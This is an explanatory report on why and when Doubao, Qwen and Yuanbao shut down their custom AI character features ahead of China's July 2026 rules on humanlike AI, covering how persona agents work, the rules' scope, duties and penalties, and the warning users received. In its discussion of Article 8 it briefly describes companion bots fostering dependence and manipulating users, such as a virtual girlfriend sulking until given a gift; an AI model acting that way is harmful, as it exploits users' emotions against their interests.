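# How ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down AI companion features before China's July 2026 rules

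## What were the AI "agents" that the three apps removed?

The "agents" were customised AI characters that people could build and talk to in Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest AI assistant apps. They included companions, such as virtual partners, as well as language tutors, writing helpers and role-play characters. The Chinese word for them is *zhinengti* (智能体), which English-language coverage usually translates as "agents". Tencent closed the feature in Yuanbao on June 30, 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba finished closing theirs, in Doubao and Qwen, on July 15, the-day China's first rules on humanlike AI services, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, took effect.

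### The three apps

The three apps are general-purpose chatbots broadly similar to ChatGPT. Doubao belongs to ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. Qwen, whose Chinese name is Qianwen or Tongyi Qianwen, belongs to the e-commerce group Alibaba. Yuanbao belongs to Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat. Custom agents were one of many features in each app.

Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly active users in March 2026 and Qwen around 166 million, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. TechNode (2026) reported slightly newer figures from the research firm QuestMobile, which on July 14 put Doubao at 382 million, Qwen at 167 million and DeepSeek, the third app in its top tier, at 130 million. Yuanbao was not in that tier, so it presumably had fewer users than DeepSeek, but the figures don't show how many fewer. On an earnings call on November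 18, 2026, Tencent's president, Liu Chiping (also known as Martin Lau), conceded that Yuanbao had missed the company's early expectations and that Tencent had sharply cut spending on it, according to 钛媒体's *元宝退？WorkBuddy进*.

These numbers cover everyone who opened the apps, including people who only wanted a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, so they don't measure how many people ever used a custom agent.

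### How a user made one

每日经济新闻's *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (2026) describes Doubao's agents as interactive characters that users made from a few basic settings, for work, daily life or entertainment. Making one took no technical skill. 吕 (2026) called the process "zero-threshold" in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai.

A university exercise shows the steps in more detail, though on a different ByteDance product. 林 (2026), in *实验：基于 Coze平台的 Rocky 智能体搭建*, took students at Xiamen University through building a character on Coze, ByteDance's separate platform for making agents. The character imitates Rocky, the small alien in a recent film. Coze has more controls than "a few basic settings" suggests for Doubao, but the core of the job is much the same:

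1. The maker gives the character a name.
2. The maker writes the persona text, a description in ordinary language of who the character is and how it should reply. Coze labels this box "persona and reply logic". Rocky is to be clever, direct, practical and cooperative, and his answers still have to be clear and useful.
3. Tools of this kind commonly let the maker add an opening line, which appears when a chat starts, and pick a synthetic voice.
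4. The maker can attach a knowledge base, meaning a set of documents. When a question comes in, the software searches them and passes relevant extracts to the AI model along with the question.
5. The maker tries the character out in a preview window, adjusts the text, and then publishes it or keeps it for private use.

Doubao and Qwen both had a shared pool of agents, some from the companies and some from users (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*, South China Morning Post). Users who did not want to write a persona could pick a ready-made character from the pool.

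Users could still edit an agent's design after the first chat. In its shutdown instructions, reproduced in IT之家's *阿里千问：拟人化互动类智能体、用户自建智能体7月10日下线* (2026), Alibaba told Qwen users to tap an agent's icon and choose "modify agent design" to see its settings. Users could export their conversations through a separate menu item, so a Qwen agent had two records, the design and the chat history.

### Why it seemed like the same character every day

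An app normally creates a character by sending the persona text to the AI model with every message, without changing the model itself. One model can therefore play all the characters of millions of users. The software typically combines the persona text, some or all of the earlier conversation, any extracts from the knowledge base and the new message, in that order, into a single long input. The model then generates a reply that fits the whole input. This is the standard technique, though the three companies' versions may have differed in detail.

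The persona text, such as a description of a dry-humoured retired sailor, keeps the agent's manner steady because the model processes it before every reply. The stored conversation carries facts from one chat to the next. A user who mentions a job interview on Monday can get a question about it on Thursday, because Monday's exchange is part of Thursday's input. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so after months of chat the software has to shorten, summarise or search the old material, and details can be lost.

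IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026) explains that Doubao users set each agent's identity, tone, expertise and speaking style, and that each agent had its own conversation memory, so switching between agents did not mix up their contexts. This was convenient for someone who used one agent as a tutor and another for recipes. It probably also did much to make a companion seem like a distinct person with whom the user had a private history.

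Just Security describes users of the social platform Rednote (Xiaohongshu) who had talked daily for two years to a character they had come to see as a lover, and others whose characters had been "trained over years" to talk like dead relatives or partners. These users probably didn't train a model in the technical sense. They refined a character's description and built up a conversation with it, which made the character specific enough to feel like a particular person.

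### One tool, two very different characters

Suppose one person makes two agents, an English tutor and a virtual boyfriend. The details below are invented, but the boxes to fill in are the usual ones.

| Setting | English tutor | Virtual partner |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ms Zhou | Yichen |
| Persona text | Patient teacher; corrects one mistake at a time; uses intermediate vocabulary | Gentle, slightly teasing boyfriend; asks about the user's day; remembers small worries |
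| Opening line | What would you like to practise today? | You're back late. Have you eaten? |
| Voice | Slow and clear | Low and warm |
| Knowledge base | Word list from a textbook | Notes on anniversaries and favourite places |
| Chat history after a month | Repeated trouble with the past tense | A quarrel with a manager, bad sleep, pet names |
| Sharing | Published in the gallery | Private |

Both kinds of agent are built the same way. Each consists of a block of persona text, some optional files and a growing log, and the same model produces the replies. To tell them apart, a company would have to examine what people had written in the boxes or what they later talked about.

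Yichen would be easy to identify as a companion from the persona text, but Ms Zhou would be harder to classify. A student who practises English with her every evening may start describing a divorce for practice, and after some weeks the conversations may no longer be mainly about learning English. Just Security also points out that a study bot can become a friend and a writing assistant can become a confidant. The Interim Measures apply to services that provide "sustained emotional interaction", which depends at least as much on how a person uses a character as on how they set it up.

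### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" could also confuse readers outside China, because in AI it now usually means a program that carries out tasks. 吕 generally defines an agent as software that takes in information, plans steps, calls on tools and completes a goal. Such an agent might book a trip or prepare a document. The Chinese term *zhinengti* covers both this kind of software and the chat characters in Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, most of which only chatted.

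A literal translation therefore suggests a much bigger retreat than the one that took place. Chen's article, for example, circulated under a headline about why ByteDance and Alibaba "are disabling AI agents in China". The article accurately describes customised characters, but someone who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that two of China's leading AI companies were giving up on software that acts for its users. Maynard makes this complaint in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, a post on a personal blog, and points out that task agents are a separate product line in which the same companies are still investing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, draws the same distinction and calls the removed characters "persona-driven chatbots".

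The overlap is partly due to timing. The character features came first, according to China Economic Review, and task agents became mainstream only in 2025, when Chinese users had already been making *zhinengti* for some time.

Maynard's own substitute, "companion chatbots", is too narrow, because many of the removed agents were not companions. China Economic Review lists language learning and scenario-based writing among their uses, alongside role-play. 甄 (2026) reported in the Southern Metropolis Daily article *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* that all three apps had tool-type agents as well as emotional ones, and that the shutdown removed both. Alibaba distinguished between the two in its notices, setting an earlier closing date for "humanlike interactive agents" and user-made agents than for the rest of Qwen's agent service, which it also closed.

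"Custom agent" is probably the least misleading English name for the whole group. With that name, a companion is a custom agent that someone uses for ongoing emotional contact, and the trip-booking software is a task agent.

### How many agents there were, and how many companions

The largest reported count is over 8 million agents, on Doubao. China Internet Watch attributes it to Zhu Jun, a ByteDance vice president, who gave it at a company conference along with a figure of 26 million monthly users. (The English text calls the agents "intelligent entities", another translation of *zhinengti*.) Caixin Global (2024) reported the same 26 million in its coverage of ByteDance's launch event on May 15, 2024, so the agent count dates from about then, more than two years before the shutdown. Doubao's audience had grown roughly thirteenfold by March 2026. The number of agents had very likely grown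 too, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

The 8 million figure is also a count of agents that people had created. It would include characters that their creators never opened again, and one person could have made dozens. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many agents were in regular use, and it does not show how many of those were companions.

Two other figures have circulated but are best treated as unconfirmed: about 19,000 agents on Qwen and over 20 million users of Doubao's English tutor. The Qwen figure seems low compared with Doubao's 8 million agents, since Doubao has only about twice as many users, but the Qwen figure may cover only agents in the public gallery. If the tutor figure is right, one of the most popular agents in China was a language-practice tool.

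Officials have published an approximate count only of agents that broke the rules. On June 26, 2026, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that a clean-up campaign had removed more than 14,000 of them, as 每日经济新闻's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) reported. Maynard also calls these "companion chatbots", but the examples in the Chinese report are agents for gambling and for digitally undressing people in photographs, which the Shanghai company MiniMax had been taking down. The total covers one city's campaign and doesn't show how many companions were on Doubao, Qwen or Yuanbao.

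Neither the companies nor the regulators appear to have published a count of companion relationships. Just Security writes that "millions of users" had built relationships with the characters on Doubao and Qwen, but gives no source. Its other statistics don't count relationships. It cites an industry estimate of 50 billion yuan (roughly $7.4 billion) for China's AI companionship market in 2025, and a survey in which more than 20% of 8,500 minors showed a tendency to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves.

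"Millions" is still believable. If one in a hundred Doubao users had a companion, that would be about 3.5 million people on Doubao alone. But that rate is a guess, and the public evidence doesn't show whether it is closer to the truth than one in a thousand, which would give about 350,000.

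## What do China's July 2026 rules on humanlike AI require?

The Interim Measures allow companies to offer AI companions to adults, but not virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. A company whose AI service provides "sustained emotional interaction" also has to tell users that they are talking to AI, look out for dependence and crises, and send a safety assessment to its provincial internet regulator. It does not need the regulator's approval before running the service. The Measures don't specify how much contact makes an interaction "sustained", so it is less clear which services count.

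### From the draft to the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the Measures on December 27, 2025 and took comments until January 25, 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance*. On April 10, it issued the final version with the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The Measures took effect on July 15, giving companies 96 days to prepare.

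The CAC's consultation draft (2025) covered any AI product that simulated human personality, thinking and communication style and engaged in "emotional interaction" with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the burden of the rules would depend heavily on whether this definition covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (2026), in a quick commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, thought that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition. Concern about the draft's scope was reasonable, since most chatbots will console a user who has had a bad day.

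The final Measures are narrower than the draft. The table compares the two on the points that mattered most to companion features, using the full translation of the final text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026), *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Emotional interaction" | "Sustained" emotional interaction |
| Tools | No list of exemptions | Exemption for customer service, knowledge, work, education and research tools without sustained emotional interaction |
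| Users under 18 | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives, even with consent |
| Older users | No characters that simulate the user's relatives or other people close to them | No such ban; guidance and risk warnings instead |
| Explicit suicide threats | A human takes over the conversation | The provider steps in and contacts a guardian or emergency contact; no mention of a human takeover |
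| After two hours | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Training AI models on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The final rules are much stricter for minors than the draft. A 16-year-old can't have a virtual boyfriend even with a parent's consent, which the draft would have allowed.

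For older people, however, the final rules are looser than the draft. A 70-year-old widow may now talk to a character modelled on her late husband, which the draft would have forbidden. Other rules may still affect such a character. Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026), also at Han Kun, note in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that a separate CAC draft on digital humans covers the use of people's faces and voices and the interests of the dead.

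Dropping the human takeover requirement probably also made the rules easier for companies with large apps to follow. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have needed trained staff on call around the clock.

### The regulators' reasons

The Measures' stated aims are to promote the "healthy development" of humanlike AI and to protect users and the public interest. On the day they took effect, Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, described them more narrowly as an effort to curb emotional dependency on companion bots. Article 10 prohibits providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or getting them addicted.

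Existing Chinese rules already covered illegal content and the labelling of AI-generated material. The Measures also cover how a company designs the interaction. Chen Zihan (2026), writing in the state newspaper Legal Daily (*从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*), explains that regulators wanted this because a companion's messages can each pass a content check but together amount to emotional manipulation.

Much of the public case for the rules concerned children. Zhong Yiming (2026), in the People's Daily Overseas Edition article *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, cites the survey of 8,500 minors mentioned earlier, in which nearly half turned to AI when something was troubling them. The article also describes a boy who began chatting with AI before he started school, stayed up late to do it and lost interest in playing outside. The survey finding doesn't show how many minors depend on AI, and one boy's story can't show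 how often using it does harm.

Under Article 6, the state also encourages providers to expand into childcare, companionship for older people and support for people with particular needs. The draft already included companionship for older people, and the final text added the other two.

### Which services fall under the rules

Under Article 2, a service is covered if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider offers it to the public in mainland China.
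2. It simulates a natural person's personality traits, thinking patterns and communication style.
3. It provides sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support, through text, images, audio, video or similar means.

The first condition excludes products for overseas users and software that a company uses only internally, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted of the draft. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover foreign companies that serve users in China, a question that doesn't affect Doubao, Qwen or Yuanbao. Jia and Long thought the draft's wording could cover them, while Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) calls this unlikely under the final text, whose wording is nearly the same.

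Article 2 also exempts customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education, scientific research and similar services, but only if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction. A product marketed as a study tool is therefore still covered if it involves such interaction.

Duan and colleagues treat "sustained" as the key word. They read the rules as mainly targeting long-term emotional companionship and excluding one-off chats with customer-service bots. For cases in between, the legal commentator Zhang Ying (2026) asks in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* how often, how long or how deeply a person must talk to a bot before the interaction is sustained. The Measures give no figure, and it is unclear whether daily use would be enough or whether the user has to feel that there is a relationship.

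### Three bots under the test

Three invented bots show how the test works. Two are from the previous section, the virtual boyfriend Yichen and the English tutor Ms Zhou. Suppose Ms Zhou is warm as well as patient. The third is a drafting assistant with no name or persona, which a user opens to write letters and reports. All three run in an app open to the public in China, so they meet the first condition.

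| Question | Yichen, virtual partner | Ms Zhou, warm English tutor | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it simulate a person? | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Is the interaction emotional? | Yes, by design | A little at first, perhaps much more later | Rarely |
| Is it sustained? | Yes | The lessons are; the emotional part may become so | The work may be |
| Do the rules apply? | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |

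The rules cover Yichen because his persona text sets him up as a companion. Even a private character like him seems to meet the first condition, since the company offers the character-building service to the public.

The drafting assistant is a work tool and should normally be exempt. A harder case would be a man who spends weeks using it to write letters to his estranged daughter, while its replies become steadily more consoling. Even then, it would be a stretch to call this companionship, because the assistant has no persona and he has a letter to finish each time.

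Ms Zhou is the difficult case. Zhang Ying points out that the test depends on the relationship a service sets out to maintain, so a personality or a voice alone, even one as warm as Ms Zhou's, doesn't bring a bot under the rules. She is almost certainly an education tool when the user creates her, but that becomes doubtful once the lessons have drifted into talk about the user's divorce.

Whether the rules then apply depends on whether regulators look at what the company built and how it presents the product, or at what happens in the chats. Ms Zhou is still a tutor on the first reading, but on the second she has become a companion. Zhang Ying thinks the first reading fits the Measures better. The wording partly supports both, since Article 2 covers companies that "provide" emotional interaction, but the exemption depends on whether a tool involves any.

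Zhang Ying also warns that the first reading may miss real harm. The commentary cites a review of 71 news reports on mental-health crises linked to AI chatbots, in which ChatGPT, a general assistant, came up most often, at 71.8%. (Zhang Ying calls this a share of cases, but it matches 51 of the 71 reports, and the review found only 36 cases.) The figure suggests that people can develop serious problems while using a product that nobody designed as a companion. It doesn't show that ChatGPT is riskier than a companion app, because ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot.

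Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, takes a stricter view of drift. In Feng Yiran's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report, Zhang says a tool would break the rules if it quietly gained "emotional memory" features and turned into a companion. That might describe a company that adds such features on purpose, but it is harder to apply to Ms Zhou, whose ordinary chat history would include the user's divorce as well as her grammar mistakes.

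The Measures also leave it unclear who the "provider" of a user-made character is, because the final text doesn't define the term. The draft defined a provider as any organisation or individual that used AI to provide a humanlike service, which might have included a user who published a character for others. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise this kind of gap. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and suggest defining the core concepts with both a general description and listed examples.

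### What a provider has to do

For services in scope, the central prohibition is Article 8, which bars providers from excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, or damaging users' real relationships. Translations differ on whether this is one offence or several. City-Yuwa's reads as a single offence, in which the provider panders to users, makes them dependent and so harms their relationships. Just Security treats the parts as alternatives, so inducing dependence would be enough. Under City-Yuwa's version, a regulator would apparently also have to show that someone's family life or friendships had suffered, which is much harder to prove. Article 8 separately forbids emotional manipulation that pushes users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, as when a virtual girlfriend sulks until the user buys her a gift.

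Other duties apply while a person is using the service:

- **Disclosure.** The provider must make clear that the user is dealing with AI and not a person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must repeat the message prominently, for example in a pop-up.
- **Time reminders.** After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to keep an eye on the time. Latham & Watkins list this as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text it applies to everyone. The user can carry on chatting.
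- **Crisis intervention.** If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If there are clear signs of suicide, self-harm or a similar danger to life or health, or the user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- **Leaving.** When a user asks to stop, the service must stop. A companion that keeps talking to hold the user back would break this rule.

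Under Article 12, providers must ask users for necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had required such contacts at registration only for minors and older people. This could be one of the more uncomfortable requirements for adults who have told nobody about a virtual partner, since they may have to name someone the company can call. Providers must also let users copy and delete their chat records, and must announce a shutdown in advance if they can.

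Disclosure and time reminders are easy to build, but detecting dependence is much harder. Zhang Linghan told Feng that no quantified standard defines "inducing addiction" or the point at which a user's emotions call for intervention. Zhang Ying gives the example of a user absorbed in long philosophical discussions, whose activity data might look much like a dependent user's. A company that intervenes too readily will annoy people and may contact their relatives for no reason, but if it waits too long, it may miss someone in danger.

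Pop-ups alone may not be enough, either. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, says in Zhong's article that regulators should also look at whether the product's design draws users into longer and more dependent use, and whether the company acts effectively once it finds a risk. In another Legal Daily article (*完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案*), Cui Jingzi (2026) proposes that in settings such as counselling, providers should disclose that the service has no professional qualifications, as well as that the character is AI. The rules don't spell out a duty to make the disclosure about qualifications.

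### Minors and adults

The rules differ by age:

| Age of user | Virtual partner or relative | Other humanlike services covered by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | Not allowed | Allowed with the consent of a parent or other guardian |
| 14 to 17 | Not allowed | Allowed, normally in minor mode |
| 18 and over | Allowed | Allowed |

A People's Daily commentary (2026), *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, defended the ban for minors by arguing that an endlessly obliging partner wastes study time, weakens social skills and leaves young people unprepared for rejection. It added that some of these apps contained sexual or violent material and that their youth modes were easy to get around. These last two points support strict age checks more than a total ban. The ban rests more on the claims about study time and social development, for which the commentary offers no data.

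The ban covers "virtual intimate relationships", with partners and relatives as examples. A virtual best friend for a 15-year-old is therefore another unclear case.

Providers must build a minor mode, a restricted setting with regular reminders of real life and time limits. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Providers must also take effective steps to identify minors, and then switch them to this mode or take other measures that national rules allow. Users must have a way to appeal if the provider gets their age wrong. Article 14 doesn't prescribe a method for identifying minors, such as an identity-card check.

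The Measures do not ban virtual partners for adults. Article 2 lists companionship among the services they regulate, and Article 14 forbids virtual partners only for minors. A company can lawfully provide an adult with a virtual girlfriend if it meets the other duties. In the Science and Technology Daily article *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (Cui Shuang, 2026), Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a Chinese industry research institute, said that the rules set "guardrails" for humanlike services and do not hold back custom agents. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said in the same article that companion and role-play agents would face a stricter compliance framework, while task agents remained outside the rules.

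The Measures allow virtual-partner services, but it may be difficult to run a popular one without breaking Article 8. People return to a companion because it is attentive and agreeable and knows them well, and these qualities can also make them dependent on it. The Measures don't define how much attachment is excessive.

### The safety assessment and the question of approval

The provider carries out the safety assessment itself and submits a report to the internet regulator of its province. Under Article 22 it must do so in any of these situations:

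- It launches a humanlike interaction service or adds related functions.
- New technology leads to a major change in the service.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- There are safety risks that could affect national security, the public interest or similar concerns.
- The CAC or another responsible department specifies a further case.

Regulators at provincial level or above can also order an assessment. Launching a service triggers an assessment, so a new companion app has to file a report however few users it has. The user thresholds probably matter most for services that were already running when the Measures took effect.

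Article 22 doesn't specify whether the thresholds are based on all of an app's users or only those who use its humanlike service. The difference would hardly matter for the largest apps, since Doubao, for example, would reach the lower threshold if one in 3,450 of its monthly users had an AI companion.

The report must cover the provider's safety measures, its training data and how it identifies and handles crises. It must also give the number and ages of users and the time they spend on the service, and describe how the provider protects minors and older people, handles complaints and has corrected earlier problems. Just Security points out that the report has no separate heading for emotional dependence, although that is the risk the rules most obviously target. A provider could report how much time users spend on the service without assessing how attached they have become.

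Article 22 requires a company to assess its service and submit the report, but has no step at which the regulator approves or rejects the service. Latham & Watkins advise that the assessment and report must come before launch, and Just Security describes a "pre-launch review process", which could be misread to mean that a company has to wait for a decision. Provincial regulators review the reports on paper once a year. If a provider hasn't done a required assessment properly, they can order it to do another by a deadline, and they can inspect the company on site.

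Providers must separately file details of their algorithms under rules that date from 2022, and China's other AI regulations continue to apply.

Article 25 requires app stores to check an app's safety assessment and filings. If the app breaks the rules, the store must respond, for example by refusing to list it, adding a warning, suspending it or removing it. A company that wants to reach users through an app store therefore needs its documents in order, even though no official has to approve them first. This could be a serious risk for a general assistant, because removing the app over a problem with its companions would also remove all its other features from the store.

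### Penalties

If another law sets a penalty for a violation, that law applies. Otherwise regulators start with a warning or public criticism and an order to fix the problem by a deadline. They can also make the provider suspend new registrations or other services. If the provider refuses to comply, or the case is serious, they order it to stop providing the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). If a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

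Even the highest fine is trivial for ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent, but an order to stop a service or removal from app stores would cost them far more. Regulators can also summon a company's legal representative or top manager if they find a significant safety risk.

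## When did each company shut its feature, and how much warning did users get?

Tencent closed Yuanbao's agents first, on June 30, 2026. Alibaba scheduled Qwen's humanlike and user-made agents to close on July 10 and the rest of its agent service on July 15. ByteDance scheduled all of Doubao's agents to close on July 15. Doubao users had 12 days' warning, while Qwen users who had made their own companion probably had six. Tencent announced the Yuanbao closure sometime in June, so its users had at most 29 days' warning.

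The table shows the number of days between each notice and the shutdown. It includes a fourth company, NetEase, whose Miaoshi service removed its agents in the same weeks.

| Company and app | Date of notice | Date of shutdown | Days of warning | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Yuanbao | June, exact day unknown | June 30 | 0 to 29 | None reported |
| NetEase, Miaoshi | June, exact day unknown | July 14 | 14 to 43 | None reported |
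| ByteDance, Doubao | July 3, evening | July 15 | 12 | "Product function adjustments" |
| Alibaba, Qwen: humanlike and user-made agents | July 4, possibly a few days earlier | July 10 | 6, possibly more | "Function upgrade and maintenance" |
| Alibaba, Qwen: all agent services | July 4, morning | July 15 | 11 | None reported |

The companies had much longer to prepare than their users did. ByteDance told Doubao users about the shutdown on the 84th of the 96 days between the final Measures and their start date. It may have spent most of that time looking for a way to keep the feature, so the late notice doesn't show that ByteDance held back a decision it had already made.

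### Yuanbao and Miaoshi

According to MLex's *China AI chat apps pull agent features ahead of emotional-companion rules* (2026), Tencent announced in June that Yuanbao's agent functions would go offline by June 30. Users had at most 29 days' warning, and possibly none, depending on when in June the announcement came.

According to 甄, who reported part of the wording, Tencent told users that once the entry point to the agents went offline, Yuanbao would stop displaying the related conversations and clear them under its data-handling rules. 甄 does not report a reason from Tencent.

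Some Yuanbao characters may have disappeared before the rest. Red Star Capital (红星资本局), a Chinese business news outlet, reported in *豆包、千问齐宣布* (2026) that many users had complained on social media about popular characters disappearing from the app in June, including Xiangliu from the fantasy drama *Lost You Forever*. These posts could describe the June 30 closure, but if they describe an earlier removal, Xiangliu's fans had less warning than other Yuanbao users.

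Miaoshi belongs to the music-streaming service NetEase Cloud Music. MLex reports that it also announced its closure in June, with the agents due to go offline by July 14, the day before the Measures took effect. Its users had at least two weeks' notice, more than users of Doubao or Qwen got. The withdrawal thus went beyond the three big assistants, but one more company is not enough to show how far it spread. Tencent and NetEase had both announced their closures before ByteDance did, yet industry insiders told 吕 in early July that they expected other mainstream platforms to follow ByteDance and Alibaba.

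### Doubao's notice

ByteDance published its notice, titled "Notice on taking Doubao's agent feature offline", on the evening of Friday, July 3. The timing is fairly certain because IT之家 reported the notice at 22:21 that night and said it was issued "this evening". Chen also dates it to Friday night.

In the notice, ByteDance said the feature would go offline on July 15 because of "product function adjustments". It advised users to back up anything important and suggested Maoxiang, its separate character-chat app, for making new agents. Users could still view their old agents and chats for a time after the shutdown, so they had longer than the 12 days to save their chats, but not to talk to their characters.

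### Qwen's two dates

Alibaba apparently sent two messages with different shutdown dates, both of which 每日经济新闻 had reported by 11:03 on Saturday, July 4. In a reminder pushed to Qwen users, Alibaba said that Qwen's "agent functions and services" would end on July 15. In a platform message, it gave July 10 as the date for humanlike interactive agents and user-made agents. In both, Alibaba warned that users would lose access to their agents' settings and past conversations at the shutdown.

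Chen treats these as two stages of one closure, probably correctly. The July 10 message covers the agents most likely to count as companions, and the July 15 reminder covers the whole agent service. If Chen is right, the agents that remained from July 10 to July 15 would have been mostly Alibaba's own tool-type agents.

Another possibility is that Alibaba planned to close user-made agents on July 10, then moved the date to July 15, in line with ByteDance. Some of the coverage would fit this explanation. *豆包千问智能体功能7月15日下线 AI拟人化互动新规同日施行* (罗, 2026) gives July 15 as the closing date for user-made agents on both apps, and so does 吕. But these reports don't mention July 10 or describe a postponement, and their reporters may have seen only the July 15 reminder.

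Qwen's feature closed on Friday, July 10, so a person who talked to a Qwen character only at weekends and saw the news on Saturday, July 4, would have had only that weekend to say goodbye and save the chats. A Doubao user with the same habits would have had two weekends.

Much of the press coverage would not have helped someone with a homemade Qwen companion. The Science and Technology Daily article by Cui Shuang, which Xinhua's website republished on July 8, gave only July 15 for Qwen, so a reader could have concluded that a week was left when there were probably two days.

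### Conflicting dates in the coverage

Most reports, including Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) and a short item by TechNode, date both notices to July 4. 吕 dates both to July 3. The evidence better fits the dates in the table, which put Doubao's notice on Friday night, July 3, and Qwen's on Saturday morning, July 4. IT之家 reported Doubao's notice on July 3, so it must have appeared before July 4. Many people would have seen a late Friday notice only the next day, and 甄 describes users receiving messages from both apps on July 4.

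A third date for the notices, June 3, is almost certainly a mistake. It appears in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026), the English counterpart of 吕's report, and would mean Doubao gave 42 days' warning instead of 12. The Chinese report gives July 3, so the English version probably has the wrong month.

Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026), dated Tuesday, July 7, refers to an earlier Trivium report from "last week" that Alibaba was taking Qwen's agents offline. If that report appeared during the previous working week, June 29 to July 3, Alibaba's plan was public before the July 4 reminder, and perhaps before ByteDance's notice.

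The July 10 message could be the explanation. 每日经济新闻 reported it alongside the July 15 reminder but did not date it separately, and it included its own stated reason, so Alibaba may have posted it earlier in the week. If so, some Qwen users had more than six days' warning, and as many as 11 if the message appeared on June 29. However, Chen dates both to Saturday morning, which is evidence against an earlier posting, and six days remains the best-supported figure.

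Some accounts say "ten days" because they count the same dates differently. English-language coverage by Chen and in The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026) appeared on Sunday, July 5, ten days before the July 15 shutdown. There are also ten full days between July 4 and July 15 if neither date counts. Ten days is a reasonable round number for the two companies together, but it is slightly too low for Doubao and much too high for a companion that closed on July 10.

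### How the warning reached users

The table counts days from when each notice first appeared, and some users must have found out later. When 吕 checked the two apps on July 4, the relevant pages no longer showed the shutdown notices, but a person familiar with the matter confirmed to 吕 that the closures were still going ahead. 吕's report came out at 18:41 that evening, less than a day after ByteDance's notice.

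The notices may have been one-time messages that disappeared after a user read them, or the companies may have taken them down. A person who first opened Doubao on Sunday might have had to learn about the shutdown from the news or other users. Further reminders would have made the short display much less of a problem, but it is unclear whether ByteDance or Alibaba sent any before the closing dates.

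The companies' stated reasons explained little. ByteDance cited "product function adjustments", which means only that the product was changing. Alibaba cited "function upgrade and maintenance", which could have suggested a temporary interruption, although it said in the same message that the agents were formally going offline. Neither phrase mentions the Interim Measures. Caixin asked both companies about the decision and got no reply.

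The shutdowns were very plausibly linked to the new rules, but the companies' notices did not give the rules as the reason. Some English-language reports make this unclear. Lv writes that the companies were "citing uncertainty" around the rules, but in the Chinese report the uncertainty is part of 吕's own account of the rules, not either company's notice. The Next Web writes that state media had confirmed that the shutdowns were about compliance. Cui's article in the state press does link the shutdowns to the Measures, but only through outside experts, and it repeats ByteDance's wording about product adjustments.

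### Was there a legal duty to warn users?

The Measures require providers to notify users before stopping a service, but the duty is light. If advance notice is impossible, a prompt public announcement that the service has stopped is enough under Article 20, according to City-Yuwa's translation.

Article 20 sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require a provider to give a reason, contact each user individually or keep the notice on display. The Measures are more exact elsewhere, such as in requiring a reminder after every two hours of use. On the wording alone, a company could apparently switch off a companion service with one day's notice and still comply.

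The exception for cases where advance notice is impossible makes sense alongside Article 24, which requires providers to limit functions or stop a service if they discover a major safety risk. A company whose characters had begun encouraging self-harm shouldn't have to wait a week before turning them off. None of the companies gave a sudden risk of this kind as its reason for shutting down its feature.

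Article 20 was not yet in force when most of these closures took place. Yuanbao's agents went offline 15 days before the Measures took effect on July 15, and the closing dates for Miaoshi and Qwen's humanlike agents also fell before then. Qwen was due to close the rest of its agent service on July 15. The Measures did not cover those remaining agents if they were only tools without sustained emotional interaction.

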